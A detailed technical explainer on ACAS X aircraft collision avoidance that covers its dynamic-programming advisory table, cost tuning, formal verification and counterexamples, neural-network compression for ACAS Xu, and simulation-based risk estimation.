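| Own vertical rate | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±10,000 ft/min | 25 |
| Time until the aircraft could be too close horizontally | 0–40 s | 41 |
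| State of the advisory, including the pilot's response | Not applicable | 19 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about 15 million states. The actions are the advisories, including giving none. The designers copied the permitted sequences of advisories from TCAS II, so, for example, the first advisory cannot be to increase the rate of climb.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* treats aircraft motion as partly random. The intruder's vertical acceleration varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The pilot's response is also random. A pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a 1-in-6 chance of doing so each second, starting immediately, so the average delay is five seconds. For a changed advisory, the chance is 1 in 4 and the average delay is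 three seconds.

The 2013 prototype scores collisions and alerts on one scale. The penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.0025 for a new alert, 0.008 for a reversal, 0.009 for a strengthening and 0.001 for a weakening, so a near mid-air collision counts as much as 400 new alerts. The system also gets a reward of one billionth for each second without an advisory, just enough to make it end an advisory that is no longer useful.

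### Solving the problem backwards

The best advisory now depends on what the system will do a second later, which depends on the second after that. Dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s, deals with this by starting at the end. Let $J_k(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking action *a* in state *s* with *k* steps left, and then making the best choice at every later step. Then

$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

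Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. With no steps left, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision and 0 otherwise. The computer starts from these final values and calculates the costs backward, one second at a time, to the longest time in the table. The best action in each state is the one with the lowest expected cost.

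This accounts for every possible path without listing each one. In the 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that there are more possible paths than particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer produced their table of about 300 megabytes in about 10 minutes.

### A small table worked by hand

A much simpler problem shows how the method works. The only state variable is the vertical gap between two aircraft, in whole units. A gap of 0 at the last step is a collision and carries a penalty of 1. At each earlier step the system either waits, which carries no penalty, or issues an advisory, which carries a penalty of 0.05.

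If the system waits, the gap grows by 1 with probability 1/4, shrinks by 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. From 0, a move in either direction produces a gap of 1. If the system advises, the pilot adds 1 to the gap with probability 0.8. Otherwise the gap changes as if the system had waited.

With one step left, the expected costs are:

| Gap | Wait | Advise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
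| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Advise |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10 | Advise |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0.05 | Wait |

The lower cost in each row, 0.15, 0.10 or 0, becomes the value of that gap for the calculation one step earlier. With two steps left:

| Gap | Wait | Advise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.125 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.155 | Wait |
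| 1 | ¼ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.10 + ¼ × 0 = 0.0875 | 0.05 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.0875 = 0.0675 | Advise |
| 2 | ¼ × 0.10 = 0.025 | 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.055 | Wait |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.05 | Wait |

The system waits at gap 0, where the aircraft are at the same height, but advises at gap 1, even though they are already apart, because advising reduces the expected later cost more at gap 1. From gap 1, successful advice produces a gap of 2, where a collision is no longer possible and the system can stop advising. Advising therefore reduces the expected later cost by 0.07, from 0.0875 to 0.0175, which is more than the 0.05 cost of advising now. From gap 0, successful advice produces only a gap of 1, where the system will have to advise again. Advising there reduces the expected later cost by only 0.02, from 0.125 to 0.105, which is less than the cost of advising.

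At gap 0, advising at both steps gives a 5.5% probability of collision, compared with 7.5% if the system waits and advises only at the last step. The table entry is still "wait" because the penalty for a collision is only 20 times the penalty for a step of advice, too low for the two-percentage-point reduction in risk to justify the extra step. If the penalty for a step of advice were less than 0.02, the entry would change to "advise".

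The entry also depends on the system being able to advise at the next step. If it could not, waiting at gap 0 would have a cost of 0.375 and advising a cost of 0.325, so advising would be the better choice. A "wait" in a computed table therefore means that waiting is the better choice given these costs and what the system can still do later, not that the state is safe.

Simplified versions of the real problem give similar results. When both aircraft are level and at almost the same height, a plot of the best actions has a notch where the system delays its alert. According to the 2012 article, this surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS II for years. In the hand-worked example, waiting only avoids the penalty for giving advice. In the fuller model, it also lets the system detect which aircraft ends up higher, so it is less likely to send the crew the wrong way and have to reverse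 its advice.

The same plots show no alerts in the last five seconds before a possible collision, for a different reason. In the simplified model, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty without changing the outcome. When the designers changed the model so that pilots might respond sooner, alerts appeared in that area too. An engineer who finds a blank area in a plot has to work out whether it reflects a sensible delay or an unrealistic assumption.

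### From the table to an advisory

The table assumes that the system knows the exact state, but sensors only provide estimates. TCAS II uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed. ACAS X keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability *b(s)*, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

In the hand-worked example, suppose the system has two steps left and assigns equal probability to gaps of 0 and 1. The average cost is 0.106 for waiting and 0.111 for advising, so it waits. It advises only when the probability of gap 1 is above 60%. Because the system averages the costs, its choice depends on how much worse one option is than the other, not just on which is best in the most likely state.

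This formula is approximate because it assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step. The method can fail when an action is useful mainly for the information it provides, such as moving a camera to get a better view. In the 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered it suitable for this problem because telling a pilot to climb has almost no effect on how well the sensors measure the other aircraft.

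Real values usually fall between the grid points, so the system interpolates the costs of each action. It doesn't interpolate the actions themselves, because "Climb" and "Descend" have no useful average. The time until the aircraft are horizontally close is uncertain, since either may turn, so the system estimates a probability for each possible time and weights the costs accordingly.

The system also cannot directly observe whether the pilot is obeying, so it infers this from the aircraft's vertical rate. If the crew has received a "Descend" advisory but the aircraft stays level, the probability that the pilot has not responded remains high. The system uses this probability when it scores the next possible advisories.

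In an encounter described by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the expected cost was 0.044 for "Descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "Climb". The system issued "Descend", then strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The expected costs of "Descend" and no advisory differed by only 0.002, so a modest change in the costs or the model could have delayed the alert.

### Written rules that remain

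ACAS X kept some written rules alongside its computed table. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe "online costs", which the system adds to the table's values during flight. Some account for information that the five state variables do not record, such as how long ago an advisory ended. Others are prohibitions, which the designers express as infinite costs.

The floor under resolution advisories is one of these prohibitions. The designers of the 2013 prototype added it by hand, assigning an infinite cost to every advisory below the same heights as in TCAS II. The floor in ACAS X is therefore not evidence that the optimisation found advisories useless near the ground.

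Coordination between aircraft also relies on written rules. The designers computed the table for an intruder without a collision avoidance system, because solving the problem for two cooperating aircraft was too complex. During flight, an infinite cost rules out any direction that conflicts with a binding message from the other aircraft.

Simulations showed that the basic rule, which gives priority to the aircraft with the lower address, needed additions. In one encounter, the aircraft with the higher address issued its advisory two seconds before the other. The aircraft with the lower address then chose the same direction, which forced the first to reverse. After more reversals, they passed 15 feet apart vertically. The designers added a penalty that makes the later aircraft accept the direction already chosen, whatever its address, and the separation in the same encounter rose to 340 feet.

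Another addition stops the aircraft with priority from reversing its advisory for 10 seconds after it receives a conflicting message, if the other aircraft is within 200 feet vertically. This gives the tracker time to detect that the other aircraft has started to manoeuvre. But it delays a useful reversal if the other crew ignores its advisory, as one crew did at Überlingen.

Designers must also choose how to handle encounters with several aircraft. TCAS II selects an advisory for each intruder and then uses rules to reconcile them. Asmar and Kochenderfer instead combined each action's costs across intruders, and compared adding the costs with using only the highest. In their example, climbing costs 11 for one intruder and 0 for the other, while descending costs 7 and 8. Climbing has the lower total, 11 against 15, but descending has the lower maximum, 8 against 11. Adding also counts the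 cost of a single alert once for each intruder, which can delay the alert when the crew has the least room to manoeuvre.

### Tuning the costs

Asmar and Kochenderfer chose their costs after several rounds of adjustment, so the cost of 0.0025 for an alert does not measure how much harm an alert does. The 2010 report had already suggested this approach, because people find it hard to say how many alerts are as bad as one collision. It is easier to set a required level of safety and then look for the alert cost that achieves it.

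Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a new table, tested it on simulated conflicts and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas, and compared the results with those of TCAS II, which ACAS X had to match or beat on every measure. They then ranked the shortcomings, identified the costs responsible, and changed those costs or added new ones before the next round.

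The first table was safer than TCAS II in simulation, but pilots would not have accepted its behaviour. It issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty infinite for every reversal after the first. By the end of tuning, ACAS X issued fewer reversals than TCAS II.

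The early tables also produced fewer alerts overall than TCAS II, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell a level aircraft to climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grows with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. Later tables replaced many of these climbs and descents with instructions to level off or to avoid climbing or descending. In the final round, the tables produced 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS II.

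ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS II because it started with mild ones and strengthened them if necessary. TCAS II more often began with a full climb or descent and then weakened the advisory, which happened more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

Experts also examined hundreds of encounters one by one, which was the most direct use of human judgement. They considered a reversal acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a new danger. Otherwise, they held that the first advisory should have been different. People have to judge what pilots will find confusing and which encounters deserve an alert, because the computer can only find the lowest expected cost.

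Judgement also shapes the model of how people and aircraft behave. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared two models of a pilot who receives a changed advisory. In one, the pilot either follows the new advisory or stops responding. In the other, the pilot may continue to follow the old one. When both aircraft were level and the pilot was responding to a "Descend" advisory, strengthening the descent was sometimes worthwhile under the second model but never under the first. The second model also led to reversals over a wider range of situations.

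The table may perform badly in situations the model leaves out. An early version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS II during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled those approaches. They later developed a variant, ACAS Xo, with its own table for such approaches.

### Is it machine learning?

According to the design papers for ACAS X, engineers specify the probabilities and costs, and dynamic programming calculates the table from them. Randomised simulations then test the result. During flight, the aircraft's computer looks up costs in the finished table and does not learn from encounters. Some accounts nevertheless describe ACAS X as machine learning. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*, an article on lessons from the Washington collision, attributes the system's predictions to machine learning and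 to Monte Carlo simulation, which runs large numbers of randomised scenarios.

Engineers can use recorded data to estimate how aircraft and pilots behave, but the computer does not use examples of good and bad advice to learn which advisory to give.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses the same kind of decision problem when the probabilities are unknown. The program tries different actions and learns from the results. The 2010 report described this as a poor fit for equipment that authorities must standardise and certify, because the equipment's behaviour would change with experience, but said that engineers could use some of these techniques before flight and then freeze the result.

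Engineers can freeze a trained neural network before flight, just as they can the ACAS X table. The table differs in that its entries come from a stated model, cost function and grid, so engineers can recalculate any of them. If the advice is bad, they can look for the cause in those choices or in the software that applies them. A neural network trained to imitate the table would add its own approximation errors.

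## Proving what the logic will do

Simulation shows what ACAS X does in the encounters someone chose to run. A proof can cover every encounter of a given kind, including the positions and speeds between test cases. But it requires a precise claim and a list of assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave, and it applies only while those assumptions hold.

Deciding what to prove about ACAS X was difficult. The system had no precise requirements, only the informal goal of improving on TCAS II, according to Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*. "ACAS X prevents every near mid-air collision" is precise but false, because no advisory can help two aircraft that are already too close. The table is also too large for a theorem prover to handle directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University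 and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, working with the ACAS X developers, therefore first proved the conditions under which each advisory is safe to follow, without using the table, and then checked whether the table's advice met those conditions.

### Deriving a safe region

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives the first version of the proof. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden decisions. Here, the motion is the flight of two aircraft, and the decisions are the advisories that change it. In the model, neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and only the aircraft with ACAS X can change its vertical rate.

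Suppose that both aircraft are level and that ACAS X issues "Climb". An obedient pilot accelerates upwards at *a*, a quarter of *g* or more, until the aircraft is climbing at *V*, at least 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The slowest climb that still counts as obedient reaches this height after *t* seconds:

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while accelerating} \\[4pt] Vt - \dfrac{V^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

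Every other obedient response puts the aircraft on or above this path, so the proof needs to consider only the slowest one. Let the intruder be a distance *r* ahead and a height *h* above, with the gap closing at speed *s*. "Climb" is safe if, at every future moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below the slowest path:

$$\text{for all } t \ge 0: \quad |r - st| > 500 \;\text{ or }\; h < y(t) - 100$$

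If the intruder is 16,500 feet ahead and the aircraft close at 800 feet per second, they come within 500 feet horizontally after 20 seconds. The slowest climb gains 461 feet by then, so "Climb" is safe for any intruder less than 361 feet above. "Climb" fails the test for an intruder 400 feet above, although a pilot who climbed harder might clear the intruder.

A late response shrinks the region considerably. In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded can move in any way within an acceleration limit, including the wrong way. If the pilot in the example accelerates downwards at a third of *g* for three seconds before obeying, the 361-foot limit falls to just over 70 feet.

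The same reasoning applies when ACAS X gives no advisory. The system can make a new decision every second, so waiting is safe if an advisory issued one second later would still be safe.

Most aircraft do not meet exactly head-on, but the model can treat them as if they did. If their straight paths pass a horizontal distance *n* apart, the 500 feet in the test becomes $\sqrt{500^2 - n^2}$. For paths 300 feet apart, that is 400 feet. If the paths are more than 500 feet apart, a near mid-air collision is impossible, whatever the aircraft do vertically.

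Jeannin and colleagues then wrote the encounter as a small program for KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. In each cycle, ACAS X keeps its advisory or switches to any other that passes the test, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no near mid-air collision occurs, however many times the cycle repeats. KeYmaera checked the version with immediate pilot responses in 76 seconds and the version with delayed responses in about three and a half minutes.

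The condition above works well in the proof but is hard to check against a table, because it refers to infinitely many moments. The researchers therefore described the region's boundary by hand with ordinary inequalities and used KeYmaera to confirm that the two forms are equivalent. Checking a table entry then took only arithmetic.

### Comparing the table with the region

The first comparison covered 4,461,600 head-on states from the July 2014 version of the table, called run 12. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the advice fell outside the safe region. In 11,524 of those states, no advisory would have been inside the region. In the other 32,782, which the researchers called counterexamples, a different advisory would have been.

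Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points for run 13, the next version, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Assuming that pilots respond after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3%. The remaining 97.7% includes states in which no advisory passes, so not all of it is safe.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), limits this test to the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory already in force and still finds about 15 billion counterexamples, which is closer to 8%.

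Both shares overstate the problem, because the test requires the first advisory to be safe even if ACAS X never changes it, and ACAS X often deliberately starts with a mild advisory. When the researchers ran some of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them.

They therefore proved a second theorem, under which an advisory is acceptable if a stronger or opposite one could still prevent the near mid-air collision later. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how late and how erratically the pilot might respond. That is at most 0.14% of the grid points, but these are the more worrying cases, because the table may have failed to give the last advisory that was guaranteed to prevent a collision.

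The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of risk because a state stops being a counterexample once no advisory can be guaranteed to work. Under the mildest assumptions about acceleration, the number fell from 266 million for an immediate response to 32 million for a five-second delay, even though responding later is not safer. The number of states in which no advisory passes rose from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion.

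The check also covers only the grid points, but in flight ACAS X interpolates between them. Suppose that advisory A has a cost of 0 at one grid point and 10 at the next, B has costs of 10 and 0, and C has a cost of 4 at both. A is best at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B both have a cost of 5, so ACAS X chooses C. Checking only the two grid points would not test C. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it.

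### What the counterexamples looked like

In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap is closing at 200 feet per second. If neither crew did anything, the climbing aircraft would pass 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. The ACAS X table gives the advisory "Do Not Climb". If the pilot levels off promptly, the aircraft gains only about 70 more feet, and the two aircraft pass with only about 30 feet of vertical separation.

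The developers traced a similar case largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would be horizontally close, and began improving that part of the system. Their simulations had also found the "Do Not Climb" problem, so in that case the proof confirmed something ordinary testing could reveal.

In other counterexamples, the fault was that ACAS X issued no advisory. In one, an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If ACAS X waits one second and the pilot climbs during that second, even a "Descend" advisory cannot then guarantee separation. But the resulting near mid-air collision barely qualifies as one, with 99.84 feet of vertical separation against a limit of 100. A count of counterexamples gives this case the same weight as one in which the aircraft would collide.

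A third case fails even when later advisories are allowed. Both aircraft are descending, the faster one 300 feet above the other, and closing horizontally at only 90 feet per second. The table's advisory for the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent ACAS X can command after that is 2,500 feet per minute, and the intruder is already descending at 3,000. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

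The researchers turned counterexamples into stress tests and passed them to the developers. They also discussed building the safe regions into ACAS X, for example by adding an extra penalty to any advice outside those regions.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

The first model did not allow intruders to turn, level off or follow advisories of their own, as real ones do. Kouskoulas and colleagues, who belonged to the team that the FAA programme appointed in 2013 to verify ACAS X independently, developed a more general method to evaluate the final version, run 15. The method first finds the periods when the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally, then calculates the highest and lowest altitudes each could reach at every moment. If the two altitude ranges stay more than 100 feet apart throughout those periods, the encounter is safe whatever each pilot does within the limits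 the method assumes.

The team tried it on a prototype, with both aircraft carrying ACAS X and coordinating their advice. Of 589,560 states, 29,295 were counterexamples. When the team ran those through the full ACAS X simulation, 3,301 ended in a near mid-air collision.

All 3,301 had a horizontal closing speed between 10 and 200 feet per second, or roughly 6 to 120 knots. Slow closure makes tau misleading, and it also keeps the aircraft close together for a long time. At 100 feet per second, they can remain within 500 feet horizontally for 10 seconds, and the advice has to keep them apart vertically that whole time. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that ACAS X relied on a faulty assumption about how long aircraft stay close, and wrote that the developers were addressing it in the final system.

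The team gave up on proving the whole system safe because some counterexamples would never be resolved. Instead, it tried to determine where ACAS X is safe, where it is not, and what trade-offs the designers had made.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated an encounter between two aircraft as a game between pilots who decide independently. They proved conditions under which the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near mid-air collision, even if the intruder makes the worst possible choices. The proof needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can accelerate, since a more agile aircraft could always force a collision.

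### Calculating probabilities

The safe-region proofs treat a highly unusual pilot response the same as a common one, while probabilistic model checking accounts for how likely each response is. The model checker takes a model of states and probabilities, like the one used to compute the ACAS X table, and calculates the chance of a specified event from every state. Unlike simulation, it cannot miss a rare sequence that the model contains.

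von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied the method to an early published design of ACAS X. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 1,400. When they counted only cases in which the pilot obeyed every advisory immediately, it fell to about 1 in 43 million. Nearly all the remaining risk in the model therefore came from pilots who responded late or not at all. The most likely failure with a prompt pilot required the intruder to increase its climb and then reduce it at exactly the wrong moment.

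Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for behaviour that would confuse a crew. In one sequence, ACAS X advised a climb for two seconds, gave no advisory for one second, and then advised a descent. Stopping one advisory and starting another did not count as a reversal and carried a smaller penalty. They suggest that the optimisation may have favoured this sequence because of the smaller penalty.

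Recomputing the table on a finer grid with the same costs led to fewer alerts but more near mid-air collisions. The finer table scored better under those costs because the extra detail allowed it to avoid penalized alerts. Finer grids reduced the risk only after new costs were chosen, and dividing altitude more finely helped most.

The calculated probabilities also depend on the grid. For the original table, the average risk was 4.9 in 10,000 on a fairly coarse grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. A simulation of 38.8 million encounters without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The model checker's answer is exact for the gridded model, but in this case that model overstated the risk.

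The independent verification team later built its own model checker. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team used it to find the most likely sequence of states leading to each kind of failure. The team confirmed many of its observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

### Neural networks in place of tables

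ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns. An early prototype needed a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some onboard computers. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which cut the memory to under 3 megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so checking the table no longer proves what the aircraft will do.

Each network has 300 neurons, each of which is either active, passing on a positive input, or inactive, outputting zero. For a given combination of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a program that Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in 2017, avoids checking most of them by considering a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. They used it to check ten properties, such as that a network never reports "clear of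 conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That property held for all 42 networks they tested, and the check took about eight hours in total. Another property took about two days on a single network, and some checks ran out of time.

Verification programs have since become much faster. These networks are now a standard benchmark in the field's annual competition, held for the sixth time in 2025. The leading programs typically answer each question about them within a couple of minutes.

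However fast the verification, each property covers a single decision, whereas a collision results from a series of decisions and the motion between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together, working backwards from collisions to see whether they could start from a safe distance. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision, so a network can pass its individual checks and still steer an aircraft into another one.

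### Checking the assumptions in flight

All these results depend on a model of the encounter, and a real encounter may differ from it. The comparison with the ACAS X table assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues point out that noisy inputs and differences between pilots make both the advisories and the resulting flight paths partly random.

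ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, tests during operation whether a proof still applies. It uses the proved model to derive conditions that the measurements must satisfy if the real system behaves as modeled. A runtime monitor checks those conditions and triggers a safe fallback if one fails.

For the safe-region proof, such a monitor would check that the intruder was still flying straight at a constant vertical rate and that the pilot had started to obey within the permitted delay. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking the advice as well, by testing each advisory from the ACAS X table against the safe region before the crew receives it and replacing any that fails with a safe one. This would work between grid points too, because the test applies to the advisory that ACAS X is about to issue. The drawback is that it adds another decision-making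 component to the system.

Such a monitor needs a tolerance for measurement noise, which again raises the problem of setting a threshold. If the tolerance is loose enough to ignore the noise, the monitor may not react until the intruder is well into a turn, and by then there may be no safe advisory left. If the pilot, rather than the intruder, has departed from the model, the fallback is another instruction to the same pilot.

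If the intruder's transponder consistently reports an altitude 300 feet too high, the error would pass every check because the intruder's apparent motion still fits the model.

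## Simulating encounters too rare to fly

Collision avoidance systems fail too rarely for engineers to measure the failure rate in flight. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each hour and the hours are independent. The chance of flying *n* hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* failure-free hours, engineers can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years for one aircraft flying non-stop.

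Collisions are rarer still. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that jet transports have one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours and fly a little over 75 million hours a year worldwide. To demonstrate that rate directly, the world's jet fleet would have to fly for about 26 years without a collision, and start again after any change to the software.

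Simulation skips the hours in which nothing happens and starts with two aircraft already close to each other. If a near mid-air collision has probability *p* in each encounter, the standard error of an estimate from *n* encounters, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

To get a standard error of 10%, the simulation has to produce about 100 near mid-air collisions (*np* = 100). That takes a million encounters if the probability is 1 in 10,000, and 100 billion if it is 1 in a billion.

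### From radar records to simulated encounters

Simulated encounters must occur in realistic proportions, or the result will depend on how often the engineers imagined each kind of conflict. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a standard encounter model, the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Encounter Model (LLCEM), from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Its researchers searched the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a probability distribution to them.

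The distribution is a pair of Bayesian networks, graphs that record which variables depend on which. One gives the starting conditions of an encounter, and the other gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. The dependencies matter because aircraft fly faster at higher altitudes, and a model that drew altitude and speed independently would generate light-aircraft speeds at 35,000 feet.

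A correlated model samples both aircraft's paths together, because a controller who turns one aircraft is often reacting to the other. Other models sample the two paths separately, for aircraft flying visually without a controller's help. New types of aircraft, such as air taxis, have little recorded traffic, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, describe a simulator that draws starting positions and a script of manoeuvres for both aircraft from such a model. The simulator then repeatedly moves the aircraft, generates sensor readings with errors, updates the estimate of the intruder's position and selects the next action.

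In their model of the TCAS sensor, the standard deviation is 50 feet for range errors and 10 degrees for bearing errors. The sensor misses 1% of readings and rounds altitude to the nearest 25 feet. The model also includes an altimeter error that stays constant throughout the encounter. Under the distribution they use, this error exceeds 100 feet about 8% of the time, and an error that large is enough to turn an apparent miss into a near mid-air collision.

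### Sampling the dangerous cases

Most encounters drawn in realistic proportions are harmless, so engineers use importance sampling. They draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then correct for this by weighting each encounter by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one encounter in 1,000 is of a dangerous type. A tenth of those end in a near mid-air collision, and no others do, so the overall probability is 1 in 10,000. If half of the simulated encounters are dangerous, each dangerous one has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, and reaching a 10% standard error takes about 1,900 encounters instead of a million.

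The reduction in simulations depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. If the sample contains very few of some dangerous type, each one has a large weight, and a single failure can dominate the estimate. If it contains none, the estimate leaves out that risk. The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling over several rounds, using the failures found so far.

### The risk ratio

Engineers run each encounter with the collision avoidance system and again without it. The risk ratio divides the weighted probability of a near mid-air collision in the first case by that in the second:

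$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of encounter *i*. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) uses a probability for each encounter, instead of a yes or no, to allow for altimeter error. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous. Because the ratio compares the same encounters with and without the system, engineers do not need to know how many occur per flight hour.

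Near mid-air collisions that occur with the system in use include those it failed to prevent and those it induced, meaning the aircraft would have passed safely if the crews had received no advice. An invented example shows why this distinction matters. Two systems are each simulated on the same million equally weighted encounters, of which 2,000 end in a near mid-air collision without any system.

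| Near mid-air collisions | No system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not prevented | 2,000 | 240 | 100 |
| Induced | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |

Both systems prevent 85% of the risk overall, so a designer cannot tell them apart by the total alone. But System B creates more than three times as many new conflicts, and in each of those the crew would have been better off ignoring the system.

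The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires a risk ratio of no more than 0.18 against an aircraft without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against one that has it. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, earlier simulations found that TCAS II cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 (a ratio of about 0.016) when both do and both crews respond.

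### ACAS Xa against TCAS II

The NTSB, citing a 2021 ICAO publication, reports that ACAS Xa offers a 20% improvement in safety over TCAS II and a 65% cut in alerts. The board explains "improvement in safety" only by saying that simulations using real-world encounter sets compared the two systems' results. It does not identify the encounter sets or the assumptions about pilot response, so the two percentages are hard to interpret on their own.

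A more detailed comparison appears in Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. It covers TCAS II version 7.1 and a development version of ACAS Xa:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | Near mid-air collisions per million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | Near mid-air collisions per million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
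| SA01 | 100,000 | Near mid-air collisions per million | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| TRAMS | 175,184 | Alerts in level flight 500 feet apart | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Encounters crossing in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

"Better" in the first three rows means a lower probability of a near mid-air collision. The LLCEM result matches the 20% that the NTSB cites and may be its source, but none of the alert figures matches the 65%. The numbers come from an unpublished FAA document, and Lee and colleagues do not give the pilot response used to produce them. They also report only totals, so the table does not show whether ACAS Xa induces fewer near mid-air collisions or prevents more.

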